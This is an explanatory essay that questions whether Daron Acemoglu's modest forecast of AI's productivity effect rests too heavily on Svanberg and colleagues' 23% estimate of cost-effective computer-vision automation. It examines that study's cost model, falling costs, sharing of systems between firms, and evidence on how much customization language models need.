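# Does Acemoglu understate AI automation by relying on Svanberg et al.'s cost estimates?

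## Where the 23 percent comes from and how Acemoglu uses it

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. In 2023, Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise global GDP by 7%. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a gain of roughly 1% in US GDP over ten years. He based his forecast on a few inputs that can be multiplied by hand.

One of those inputs is 23%, which represents the share of the work AI could do for which using AI would be cost-effective. The number comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 working paper by Svanberg, Li and colleagues on computer vision (software that interprets images), and Acemoglu applies it to AI of every kind. Because he multiplies his inputs together, any error in the 23% changes the forecast proportionally. If the right figure were 46%, the forecast would double. Whether he understates AI automation therefore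 depends a good deal on what the 23% measures and whether it suits his use of it.

### The calculation

Economists who study automation usually break occupations into tasks, which are units of work such as a baker checking whether the ingredients have spoiled. The standard list of about 19,000 tasks comes from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task is exposed to AI if AI could technically perform it or speed it up, whether or not that would save money. The cost-effective share is the fraction of exposed work, weighted by pay, for which AI costs less than human labor.

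Acemoglu wants to get from tasks to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. When TFP rises, an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. The bridge is Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, states it for an economy of many sectors:

% change in TFP ≈ sum over sectors of (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × (% productivity gain in that sector)

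In Acemoglu's version, tasks replace sectors and combine directly into a single final good, so each task's weight is its share of GDP. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.1%. The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it works better for small changes than for large ones. Acemoglu also applies it only to cost savings on work that people already do. He leaves out faster scientific progress, for instance, because he does not expect large advances of that kind within ten years.

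With that in hand the forecast takes three multiplications.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI affects | 0.20 exposed × 0.23 cost-effective | 0.046 |
| Average cost saving where it does | 0.27 labor saving × 0.535 labor share | 0.144 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.046 × 0.144 | 0.0066, or 0.66% |

The middle row includes the labor share because the 27% saving applies only to labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of costs, so the saving on the total cost of a task is about 14.4%.

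The 20% comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate how much of each O*NET task AI could do. Acemoglu kept the tasks rated above 50% and weighted occupations by their wage bills. The 27% is the average speedup in two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT made people 40% faster at short writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer-service agents 14% faster.

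Eloundou and colleagues rate what AI could eventually do, but not when or at what cost, and a ten-year forecast needs both. Acemoglu fills this gap with the 23% figure from the vision study, which he extends to other kinds of AI. In a footnote, he calls this extrapolation "not an innocuous step" and explains that he has no comparable estimate for those other kinds.

### How Svanberg and colleagues got 23%

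Earlier studies of AI exposure had conflated whether AI could do a task with whether a firm would want to pay for it. Svanberg and colleagues set out to separate the two questions. They chose computer vision because researchers understood its costs better than those of other AI.

Svanberg et al. found many O*NET tasks too broad, so they paired each task with the more specific "direct work activities" that O*NET attaches to it. For example, one task has medical staff operate ultrasound or X-ray equipment and interpret the images, but only interpreting the images counts as a vision task. They found 190 activities that vision systems might take over in some way, reviewed the 1,922 resulting pairs by hand, and identified 420 vision tasks, 414 of which exist in US non-farm businesses.

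Svanberg et al. counted only a fairly narrow set of tasks. They excluded driving and flying, which require much more than vision. They also excluded tasks whose criteria change every time, such as checking how the costumes for a new production look under stage lights, and reading gauges that would be cheaper to connect directly to a computer.

Next they needed to know how accurate a system would have to be. Through Prolific, an online panel, they found people familiar with each occupation and asked for the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They averaged about nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the mean of the other tasks, 92% accuracy. Accuracy matters because the cost of a vision system rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. The number of categories the system has to tell apart also matters, but pilot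 surveys didn't produce usable answers about it, so the researchers estimated it themselves from the task descriptions.

The cost model comes after this. It assumes that a firm starts with an existing vision model and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on data from the particular task. The firm then pays for engineering, data and computing:

- Engineering costs $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, whatever the task. The building cost covers six months of work by six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, four engineers from the client firm for most of their time, and a small amount of an expert's time.
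- Data costs depend on the survey. Where a workplace already stores images along with the outcome (an X-ray and its diagnosis, say), a training example costs next to nothing. Where somebody would have to buy special equipment, it can cost about $20.
- Computing covers training, yearly retraining and daily use, at $0.34 for an hour on a rented graphics processor, with that price falling by 22% a year.

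The engineering figures come from one case study, which did not involve a vision system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, describes the case as a real IBM project for time-series forecasting, which means predicting future values from past ones. Svanberg and colleagues use its figures to set the largest fixed cost for 414 different vision tasks, from inspecting baggage to checking that trays hold the required items. They defend using the same figure for every task by arguing that it reflects the complexity of the engineering process rather than of the individual task. The figure may be about right on average, but one project is not enough evidence to show that.

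Computing, by contrast, costs little once the system is running. The model's upper bound is one processor hour for each hour of human work the system replaces, which costs about 40 cents after allowing for idle time.

The last piece is the decision. The model adds up the costs of a system over a life of five years and discounts future years at 5%, so that a dollar spent next year counts for about 95 cents today. It does the same for the labor:

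```
system cost = building + data + first training
            + maintenance, new data, retraining and running costs
              over five years, discounted

labor cost  = wage × 1.449 × task's share of the job × number of workers
              over five years, discounted

automate only if system cost < labor cost
```

The 1.449 multiplier converts wages into what employers pay including benefits. The task's share of the job comes from O*NET's ratings of each task's importance. The system only has to match an acceptable worker, so the model assumes equal performance and compares only costs. It covers systems that replace the human at a task, not those that help a worker do it.

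No public data set records how many workers at a given firm do a given task, so Svanberg and colleagues had to construct their own estimates. They assume that a single workplace employs ten occupations in equal numbers, and that the number of occupations rises slowly as a firm adds workplaces. A firm with 500 people on one site would then have 50 in each occupation. They point out that this fails for chief executives, but the cost comparison requires some such assumption because the case for automating a task depends on how many people share it.

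### A bakery

The paper's own example makes the logic plain. A small bakery has five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. Is it worth buying a vision system that spots spoiled ingredients? According to O*NET, checking the quality of food makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. Five bakers at $48,000, times 6%, gives a possible saving of about $14,000 a year. (Svanberg and colleagues call the $48,000 a salary. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a plain-language summary by some of the same researchers, calls it average annual compensation, in which case benefits are already in it.)

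Saving $14,000 a year for five years is worth roughly $64,000 after discounting. Over the same period, with the same discounting, engineering alone costs about $2.9 million, of which $1,765,000 is for building the system and $1.1 million is for maintaining it. The bakery would lose money even if it got the system for free, because a year of maintenance costs 17 times what the system saves in a year.

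Svanberg and colleagues also work out a "bare-bones" case, in which an existing model is already close to what the firm needs. Data and computing cost nothing, and two engineers do the job for $165,000, plus $122,840 a year in upkeep. That comes to about $0.72 million over the five years, which is still eleven times what the bakery would save.

Each baker's share of the task is worth about $13,000 over the life of the system, so a firm would need roughly 220 bakers to cover the engineering cost in the standard case and about 55 in the bare-bones case. The paper's term for this break-even point, above which the system is cheaper than human labor, is the minimum viable scale. The model assumes that the system can recognize a bad egg, so the bakery rejects it only because of its cost.

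### The result, and how solid it is

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of what US non-farm businesses pay for labor, and vision tasks that firms could profitably automate account for 0.4%. The ratio of the unrounded figures is 23%. Counting jobs gives a similar ratio, with 36% of jobs including at least one vision task and 8% including at least one that the employer could profitably automate.

The 23% comes mostly from very large firms. Svanberg et al. estimate that the median employee works at a firm where almost none of the vision tasks are worth automating. Even a firm of 5,000 people, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The aggregate reaches 23% because giant employers pay for so much labor.

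Svanberg et al. acknowledge several weaknesses, two of which are central to their cost model. The data behind their cost curve include no system with an accuracy above 95%, yet about 40% of the vision tasks require more than that. For those tasks they extend the curve beyond the data, and small errors in its slope can produce large errors in cost. They report in one place that using curves from other research made no substantial difference, but warn in another that such extrapolations can have "more substantial effects", so it is somewhat unclear how serious the problem is.

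The survey is the other weak point, because its respondents know the jobs but mostly don't know AI. "Accuracy" has an exact meaning in machine learning that a hairdresser or a truck driver has no reason to know. Respondents may have only a vague sense of how many mistakes are tolerable, or may count mistakes from other parts of the work. Since cost rises steeply with accuracy, a loose answer of 99% instead of 95% would make a real difference to whether a task is judged cost-effective to automate.

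In their one check against outside data, Svanberg and colleagues test how well their measures of vision exposure and economic attractiveness explain differences in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020. The measures explain 10.9% of the variation, slightly more than the best rival measure. This is weak support for the 23%. If vision tasks come to 1.6% of pay, automating them can hardly have changed unemployment across whole groups of occupations, so the measures probably reflect something else about the jobs. A correlation across occupations also can't establish whether the overall level should be 23%, 10% or 50%.

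Li and colleagues provide a better test by repeating the exercise on the same vision tasks with a different method. They let firms choose partial automation, where the system handles some of the visual work and people do the rest, and found that 10.8% of vision-task pay was worth automating at firm level. Of that, 8.4 points are partial automation and 2.4 are full. The extra option alone might be expected to raise the total, but the inputs changed too. Engineering costs rose to $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, in 2024 dollars. Retraining went from once a year to six times, and development now includes a thousand rounds of initial training. The new model also bases its accuracy target on workers' typical error rate rather than the worst acceptable rate. Because all of this changed at once, it's hard to say which change did the most to halve the figure.

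The most direct attempt to redo the estimate produces 10.8% instead of 23%. Using that figure in Acemoglu's formula lowers the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to about 0.3%, which makes his forecast look high. Someone who thinks 23% is too low for Acemoglu's purpose therefore has little basis for arguing that Svanberg et al. miscalculated, and has to argue that they measured the wrong thing for a forecast of this kind.

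Svanberg et al.'s 23% is a share of pay, which suits Acemoglu's formula because his 20% is also weighted by pay. It covers only computer vision, and the tasks that computer vision could do account for a small share of wages. Svanberg et al. assume that each firm pays for its own system for each task, without sharing the cost with other firms. They use wages from 2022 and cloud prices from April 2023, and Brookings describes their firm-level result as "just a snapshot at one moment in time". Acemoglu presents the 23% as the share that firms can feasibly and profitably automate "within 10 years". Svanberg et al. set no such horizon and estimate the share that would have been cost-effective to automate straight away.

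## Should the share rise as AI gets cheaper?

Acemoglu kept his ten-year wording in the version published in *Economic Policy*, although Svanberg and colleagues give the 23% "at today's costs". MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an article about his work, attributes the ten-year horizon to Svanberg and colleagues' vision study. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* in June that Acemoglu still expects firms to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, and AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% over a decade.

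The mismatch wouldn't matter if firms took about ten years to adopt AI uses that are already profitable, because today's profitable share would then be a fair guess at what they will have automated by the mid-2030s. Acemoglu does expect slow adoption, and notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had any investment in AI in 2019. But he lists slow adoption as a reason why his forecast may be too high even with the 23%, so he can't also use it to offset falling costs.

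### The objection

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula. They object that holding the share at 23% amounts to assuming that costs won't fall for a decade. They replace it using a chart from Svanberg and colleagues, which simulates how much vision work would be worth automating if the cost of a whole system fell by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel read the share after ten years as about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year and about 80% if they fall by 50%.

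These readings look about right. Svanberg and colleagues find that a system worth twice as much to the firm, at the same cost, would raise the share from 23% to 30%. Halving the cost has the same effect on the decision as doubling the value, so one halving is worth about seven percentage points. They also find that it takes exponential falls in cost to produce linear gains in the share, so the next few halvings should add roughly seven points each. That gives a rough rule to set beside the chart:

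| Yearly fall in system cost | Cost left after ten years | Share worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23% |
| 10% | 35% | about 34% |
| 20% | 11% | about 46% |
| 22% | 8% | about 48% |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 80% (from the chart) |

The rule fails in the last row, where ten halvings would take the share to 93%. That is too high because some tasks are spread across many small firms, each with so few people doing them that even a very cheap system isn't worth buying. Svanberg and colleagues find tasks that would not justify a $1,000 system.

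The problem is with the rates. Aghion and Bunel take the 50% from a finding that the computing power of language models has doubled every nine to ten months since 2016. That trend is in how much computing the models use, not in its price. A lab that doubles the computing behind a model spends more on it, unless the price of computing halves at the same time. Aghion and Bunel have their own doubts about this rate and use the 80% only as the top of their range.

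Their central case uses 22%, which is at least a price trend, but only for computing. The chart covers the cost of the whole system, including engineers and data. Reading the chart at 22% therefore assumes that engineers and data get cheaper as fast as computing does. Svanberg and colleagues already allow for computing prices falling at that rate in their 23% estimate.

Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, raised the same objection in the same month, June 2024, in *Gen AI*, a report for the bank's clients (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). The report compares his forecast with Acemoglu's. Briggs expects generative AI to automate 25% of all work tasks once firms have fully adopted it, while Acemoglu's figure is 4.6%. Briggs argues that new technologies tend to get cheaper quickly, and that an application costs very little to deploy once developed.

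Briggs also breaks down the gap between Goldman's forecast of a 9.2% TFP gain and Acemoglu's of 0.53%, a lower estimate that assumes smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Acemoglu's 23% share, which counts only tasks that Goldman describes as cost-effective "today", accounts for 4.3 of the 8.7 points between them. A further 2.4 points come from workers moving to other jobs and from new kinds of work, which Acemoglu leaves out. The split depends somewhat on the order in which one changes the assumptions, so Briggs averages two orders.

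About half the gap therefore comes from the 23%. But Briggs is "very sympathetic" to the argument that automating many exposed tasks doesn't pay today, and he allows that it may not pay within ten years either. His 25% assumes full adoption and applies no cost filter. That may be a reasonable guess about the long run, but it doesn't help much in deciding what the share should be in 2034.

### Acemoglu's reply

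Acemoglu explains in a footnote why he left the cost scenarios out of his baseline. He argues that doubling the capacity of graphics processors need not halve the cost of doing a task with AI, because extra computing brings diminishing returns, other inputs become bottlenecks, and the current design of AI models has limits. He later identifies these other inputs as programming and data.

He then tries a higher share as a robustness test. He writes that the share might reach 30% if costs fell "very rapidly, such as 10% a year". AI would then affect about 6% of GDP, and the ten-year TFP gain would rise to about 0.9%. He calls even this gain "quite modest" and a 10% yearly fall "quite aggressive". He also says that raising the fraction of tasks affected is the only change that would make a sizable difference to his results, so he agrees with his critics that the forecast is sensitive to this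 fraction.

The point about bottlenecks is correct and is a good answer to Aghion and Bunel's use of the 22%, but it doesn't justify the baseline. If programming and data hold back the fall in costs, total costs fall more slowly than chip prices but still fall. A constant 23% requires them to stay at their 2022 level for ten years.

It is also odd to call a 10% annual fall in costs aggressive, because it is the slowest of the three scenarios that Svanberg and colleagues simulate. They describe the 20% scenario as rapid, though they don't claim that any of the three is likely. The 30% share also looks slightly low for a 10% annual fall. Halving costs once raises the share to 30%, and costs falling by 10% a year would halve in under seven years. After ten years, the share would be about 34% and the TFP gain closer to 1%. To reach 30% after ten years, costs need to fall by only about 7% a year.

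In an interview that Nathan and Grimberg published alongside the Goldman forecasts, Nathan asked Acemoglu whether AI would improve and get cheaper, as earlier technologies had. Acemoglu answered "Absolutely", then explained why more data and more processors might not make models much more capable. His explanation was about capability, but the 23% depends on the cost of building a model into a firm's work, which could fall a lot even if the model never improved.

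### Which costs hold the share down

The choice between 23%, 30% and 50% depends on what makes up a vision system's cost. Svanberg and colleagues test this by changing one assumption at a time. In their low-cost case for computing, the price of an hour on a rented processor drops from $0.34 to $0.10, about the same as five years of 22% annual declines. This changes the result relatively little, so cheaper chips alone can't raise the share to Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

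It also weakens a pessimistic argument. In Nathan and Grimberg, Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, doubts that AI will ever become cheap enough to automate a large share of tasks, partly because chips are so complex to make that few companies may be able to compete. He may be right about chips, but they are a small part of what a firm pays to fine-tune its own vision model.

Engineering, data and the required accuracy matter more. Svanberg and colleagues' low-cost cases cut engineering costs by 80% or data costs by 50%, and none of the single changes they tried raised the share above 33%. This is the best evidence for Acemoglu's caution, because an 80% cut in engineering, the largest fixed cost, is a big change, and his robustness test already raises the share most of the way to 33%.

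Cutting several costs together raises the share more. In the bare-bones case, which assumes free data, free computing and only two engineers, it reaches 49%. Svanberg and colleagues call these assumptions "extremely aggressive". The result is almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's 50%, so their figure requires the typical vision project to be about as cheap by 2034 as the bare-bones one. That could happen if general-purpose models become good enough that firms rarely need to fine-tune them, but it doesn't follow from falling chip prices.

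### Are engineering and data getting cheaper?

Acemoglu relies on programming as a bottleneck, but it is also where he reports the largest savings from AI. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set task 55.8% faster than those without it. Acemoglu leaves this result out of his average labor saving on the grounds that the task was unusually well defined and that Copilot had trained extensively on similar material. Those are fair reasons not to apply the result to office work in general, so it may have little bearing on the 27% average saving. But it bears directly on the 23% share, because part of the cost of building AI systems is the cost of programming.

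If the entire engineering bill fell by 56%, five years of engineering for the bakery's spoiled-food detector would cost about $1.3 million instead of $2.9 million, and the firm would need roughly 100 bakers to cover it instead of 220. The actual saving could be smaller, because engineers also have to find out what the client needs and connect the detector to the firm's existing systems, and faster coding helps less with that work. It could also be larger, because Copilot ran on a relative of GPT-3 at the time, and coding tools have improved enormously since then.

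Even so, a 56% cut in engineering costs is smaller than the 80% cut in Svanberg and colleagues' sensitivity tests, so on its own it would leave the share somewhere between 23% and 33%. Raising the share above 33% would take cheaper data as well, or a cut in engineering costs well beyond 80%, which they didn't test.

The most recent estimate, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, doesn't settle whether engineering has become cheaper, because they took their engineering, data and computing costs from the earlier study. Their figures for building and maintaining a system are both about 21% higher than the originals, which looks like an adjustment for inflation. If so, they assume that a vision project takes as much paid engineering as it did in the 2021 case study, before AI coding tools were in general use. Their 10.8% estimate helps show how partial automation changes the answer,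 but it provides almost no evidence that costs have stayed high, because they assumed high costs when calculating it.

Li and colleagues have new evidence on data. They fine-tuned a vision model under 80 combinations of model size, number of training examples and number of categories to tell apart, then estimated how much more labor a system could replace if the firm spent more on each input. For a task with two categories, such as defective or not, and 25,000 examples, 1% more data raises the share of labor replaced by only about 0.01%. With 500 categories, the figure is about 0.02%. Most of the vision tasks they looked at have fewer than ten categories, so many firms could probably use less data and lose little. They say most vision work isn't worth automating at firm level because of fixed development costs, which again points to engineering as the obstacle.

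Svanberg and colleagues also expect data and engineering to get cheaper, though less predictably than computing. Firms may already have collected and labeled the images they need for other purposes, better developer tools may shrink the engineering team, and better general-purpose models may need less fine-tuning. They add that the slowest of these improvements will tend to set the overall pace, because costs that fall quickly soon become a small part of the total. Acemoglu makes the same bottleneck argument, but he uses it to justify leaving falling costs out of his estimate, while they use it to explain why costs will fall slowly.

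If one otherwise accepts the vision study, a share between 30% and 50% therefore seems more reasonable than 23% for a forecast that ends in the mid-2030s. Costs would have to halve once in ten years for the share to reach 30%. A 50% share would require engineering and data costs to fall as fast as chip costs, or something equivalent, and there is much less evidence for that.

### What a higher share does to the forecast

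With Acemoglu's other inputs fixed, higher shares give these forecasts:

| Cost-effective share of exposed work | Share of GDP affected | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (baseline) | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 30% (his robustness test) | 6% | about 0.9% |
| 50% (costs fall 22% a year) | 10% | 1.4% |
| 80% (costs fall 50% a year) | 16% | 2.3% |
| 100% (no cost filter) | 20% | 2.9% |

The higher rows probably overstate what falling costs would do within the decade, because they include every task as soon as automating it becomes profitable. If firms take five years to act, the share of tasks automated in 2034 would be the share that was profitable to automate in 2029. With costs falling by 22% a year, that would be about 36% instead of 50%, and the TFP gain would be about 1%.

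Holding the average saving fixed is also a simplification. A task that has only just become worth automating saves the firm almost nothing, since the system costs nearly as much as the workers did. But cheaper systems save more on the tasks that were already worth automating. It's not obvious which effect is larger, and we can't work it out from Acemoglu's formula, because the experiments behind his 27% did not subtract the cost of the AI.

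Aghion and Bunel end up much higher than any row of the table. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, or about 6.8% over the decade, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The share worth automating is only one of four inputs they change:

| Input | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Cost-effective share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
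| Labor saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labor share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Aghion and Bunel don't really disagree with Acemoglu on the last input. They give 0.57 as his value, but his published paper has 0.535 for exposed tasks and 0.576 for the whole economy. Their labor saving is higher because they include the Copilot experiment and use a later, larger effect from the customer-service study, in which the AI assistant helped more after the first few months.

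The biggest difference is exposure, which Aghion and Bunel put at 60% and Acemoglu at 20%. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated occupations by the abilities they require, whereas the 20% comes from ratings of individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP but assume the GDP share would be similar. They also report a task-based estimate of 18.5% for advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's number, and use it as the bottom of their range. With exposure at 20% and their other three inputs unchanged, their estimate would fall from 0.68 to about 0.23 points a year.

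## Does a figure for vision systems built firm by firm apply to today's AI?

Acemoglu acknowledges that he extends an estimate for vision systems to every kind of AI. This rests on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that adapting a language model to a job costs as much as adapting a vision system. The second is that each firm pays for its own system, as Svanberg and colleagues assume in their 23% estimate, whereas the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sell the same model to all their customers.

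### Sharing one system between firms

The bakery with five bakers could not justify spending $2.9 million on engineering for a saving worth $64,000. If about 45 such bakeries shared one detector, their combined savings would just cover the engineering cost. If 450 shared it, each would pay about $6,400 for engineering and save ten times as much. The detector would cost the same to build and work no better, but far more workers would use it.

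Svanberg and colleagues also compare the cost of a system with the pay of everyone who does the task in an industry, or in the whole economy, instead of the pay of one firm's workers. If a single system did every instance of a task nationwide, 88% of the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating, compared with 23% for separate firms at the same system costs. Most of the increase appears when a system is shared only within an industry group, a fairly narrow category in official statistics. Using 88% instead of 23% in Acemoglu's formula would raise the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to about 2.5%.

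Large firms can't reach this scale alone. Even a company the size of Walmart would find about 15% of its vision work not worth automating. A firm is also unlikely to take over its market by being good at vision, because vision tasks are a small part of most firms' costs. The scale has to come from one company building a system and selling it to others, which Svanberg and colleagues call AI-as-a-service.

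They expect this to be slow, for several reasons:

- A system built for one task may not work on a similar one. O*NET puts reading X-rays and reading ultrasounds in the same task, but a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasounds.
- The images needed for fine-tuning sit inside the firms that do the work, and those firms may not want to release them.
- Getting many firms onto one platform takes salespeople and advertising, and both managers and workers resist change.

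Private data seems the most serious of these obstacles for vision. The evidence that selling is an obstacle is weaker. Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blogger's figure that sellers of business software close as few as 20% of deals, but a customer who turns down one seller may buy from another.

They also simulate how fast sharing might spread. Each system starts out serving one firm's worth of work, and the amount it serves then grows by 5%, 10% or 20% a year. They call 20% very rapid and find that it would bring significant automation within a decade, while 5% would take decades to reach the full potential. Doubling the work a system serves has nearly the same effect as doubling its value, which adds about seven percentage points, so one can estimate the shares after ten years:

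| Yearly growth in scale | Scale after ten years | Share worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 firm's worth | 23% |
| 5% | 1.6 | about 28% |
| 10% | 2.6 | about 33% |
| 20% | 6.2 | about 41% |

Even the fastest case ends far below 88%. That's a plausible forecast for a company that inspects machine parts and signs up one factory after another, but a poor one for a general-purpose model, which its developer can offer to every firm at once. Each firm still has to fit the model to a particular job, so the case for 23% depends on how much that work costs.

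### What the 2026 follow-up adds

For their follow-up, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations. They then used GPT-4o, with five researchers checking its answers, to estimate how many visual judgments each task involves, how many possible outcomes each judgment has, and how much of the task is visual. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 yes-or-no judgments on things like the oil level, plus listening to the engine, which a vision system can't do.

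In their model, the firm chooses how accurate a system to buy. The share of visual labor saved is

```
              uncertainty before − uncertainty after AI
share saved = ---------------------------------------------------
              uncertainty before − uncertainty a worker leaves
```

up to a maximum of 100%. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for equally likely options is the logarithm of their number. Suppose a radiologist has to pick one of 100 equally likely findings, and the AI narrows them to ten. That removes half of the entropy, so the model credits the AI with roughly half of the work.

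Li and colleagues' model assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. They base that mainly on psychology experiments in which reaction times rose in line with entropy, but reading scans in a hospital is very different from choosing between signals in a laboratory. They also cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions didn't always improve their diagnoses, so the model may overstate what partial automation saves.

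The results depend almost entirely on how widely firms share a system. If all the firms in an industry group share one for each task, the share of vision pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%, and if the whole economy does, it reaches 99.6%. Partial automation makes up most of the firm-level figure but only 3.8 points of the 99.6. In Li and colleagues' results, partial automation is mostly what firms settle for when they can't share the cost, though they conclude that it is often the best long-run outcome.

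The 10.8% can't simply replace the 23%, because the studies count different things. Svanberg and colleagues count all the pay for a task once it is worth automating, while Li and colleagues count only the labor the system saves on the visual part of the task.

Acemoglu's formula multiplies the cost-effective share by a 27% labor saving. The 10.8% already measures labor saved, so multiplying it by 27% discounts the saving twice, and the resulting 0.3% TFP gain is probably too low. Leaving out the 27% would give about 1.2%, which is too high because it treats exposed tasks as entirely visual and ignores what the systems cost. The follow-up therefore doesn't show that Acemoglu's forecast is twice what it should be.

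Someone defending Acemoglu can point out that the firm-level figure in Li and colleagues' study fell by half even though firms gained the option of partial automation. A critic can answer that nearly all vision work is worth automating once an industry shares its systems, even if costs fall no further. The study can't settle which figure applies, because it assumes each degree of sharing instead of measuring how much firms share. Li and colleagues describe sharing within an industry as realistic in the near term, but they also write that providers for particular industries mostly don't exist yet. They don't model the costs of sales and data access, which were the earlier study's reasons for doubting sharing.

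### The last mile

Brookings gives the best general argument for applying the vision result to other AI. It argues that fitting a general model to a particular use, which it calls the "last mile", stays expensive even when a good model is available off the shelf. On this view, a firm with cheap access to a language model would still have to pay to adapt it to insurance claims, test it and connect it to the firm's records. Brookings considers vision and language similar enough to have similar economic effects, but admits that the economics of language models were not yet well understood.

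Svanberg and colleagues already assume in their cost model that the firm starts from a general vision model, so the existence of such models doesn't refute it. But they say that language seems to generalize across contexts much better than vision does. Developers have more complete text data to train on, and language models make better use of unlabeled data. Fine-tuning a language model may also be cheaper, since many firms already store customer chats, emails and internal documents. Svanberg and colleagues still expect firms to need fine-tuning for specialized knowledge, such as the details of their own products, and they leave it to future research to determine how many language tasks need none.

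That open question matters a great deal for Acemoglu's estimate. Svanberg and colleagues say the study behind his 20% exposure figure covers only language tasks, so he is multiplying the share of work that language models could do by the share of vision work that is worth automating.

Acemoglu's 27% labor saving is also a poor match for the 23%, which is for custom systems that replace a worker. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, one of the two behind the 27%, people used ordinary ChatGPT to work faster. No employer had to spend $1,765,000 to get that saving. When workers can use a model as it is sold, the break-even point may be a single worker, and the size of the firm hardly matters.

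### Could the bakery use a general model?

A baker could now photograph the eggs and ask a general-purpose model whether they look spoiled. If the answers were reliable, the bakery would need no engineers, and the 23% figure would be out of date even for vision tasks.

Current models are still unreliable at seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

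Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so its results are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. But models also do badly on vision in other tests. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception accounts for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and abstract reasoning for 5%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes puzzles such as counting the separate regions of a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (11%), while three people averaged 96%.

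The weakness is uneven, though. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where objects are after something has moved. On questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions. So a firm can't tell from a model's general reputation whether it will handle a particular visual task. The firm has to try the model on its own images and have somebody check the results.

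Some tasks also depend on information that isn't available to train a general model. One manufacturer that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its proprietary parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A model's developer is unlikely to have pictures of those parts, however good the model becomes. The assumption that firms must pay for customization therefore still looks reasonable for many vision tasks.

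### How much customization language models need

The evidence is quite different for text. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that are at least partly text-based. Its team overlaps with those behind both vision studies. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager could accept the output without edits. Across all models, 60% of outputs met the minimum standard, and about half were at least as good as an average worker's.

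This partly answers the question that Svanberg and colleagues left open, since it suggests that general models can do a large part of text work without a separate system for each task. It doesn't show that the last mile has disappeared. Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so they excluded the least promising work. A written example of a task also includes much of the information needed to complete it, whereas someone in a firm may have to search a database or ask a colleague for that information. If 40% of outputs aren't good enough, someone also has to identify them.

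More direct evidence comes from firms that use AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a series of steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) conducted 20 case studies and surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems. It found that 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model (giving it written instructions) instead of training it further. This counts against fine-tuning as the normal route, at least for language. However, the sample covers only deployed systems, so it would miss any projects that needed fine-tuning and were too expensive to finish.

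The same survey gives some support to the last-mile argument. Practitioners named reliability as their main difficulty, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Firms seem to have avoided much of the cost of data and training, but they still pay workers to check the model and engineers to build around it, and engineering was already the largest fixed cost in the vision study.

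The closest match to today's AI in Svanberg and colleagues' paper is probably the bare-bones case, which needs only two engineers. Its assumptions are extreme for vision projects but much less so for a firm that prompts a ready-made language model, though that firm also pays for each use of the model and for checking its work. The bare-bones case gives a share of 49%, which is a better starting point than 23% for the language tasks in Acemoglu's 20%.

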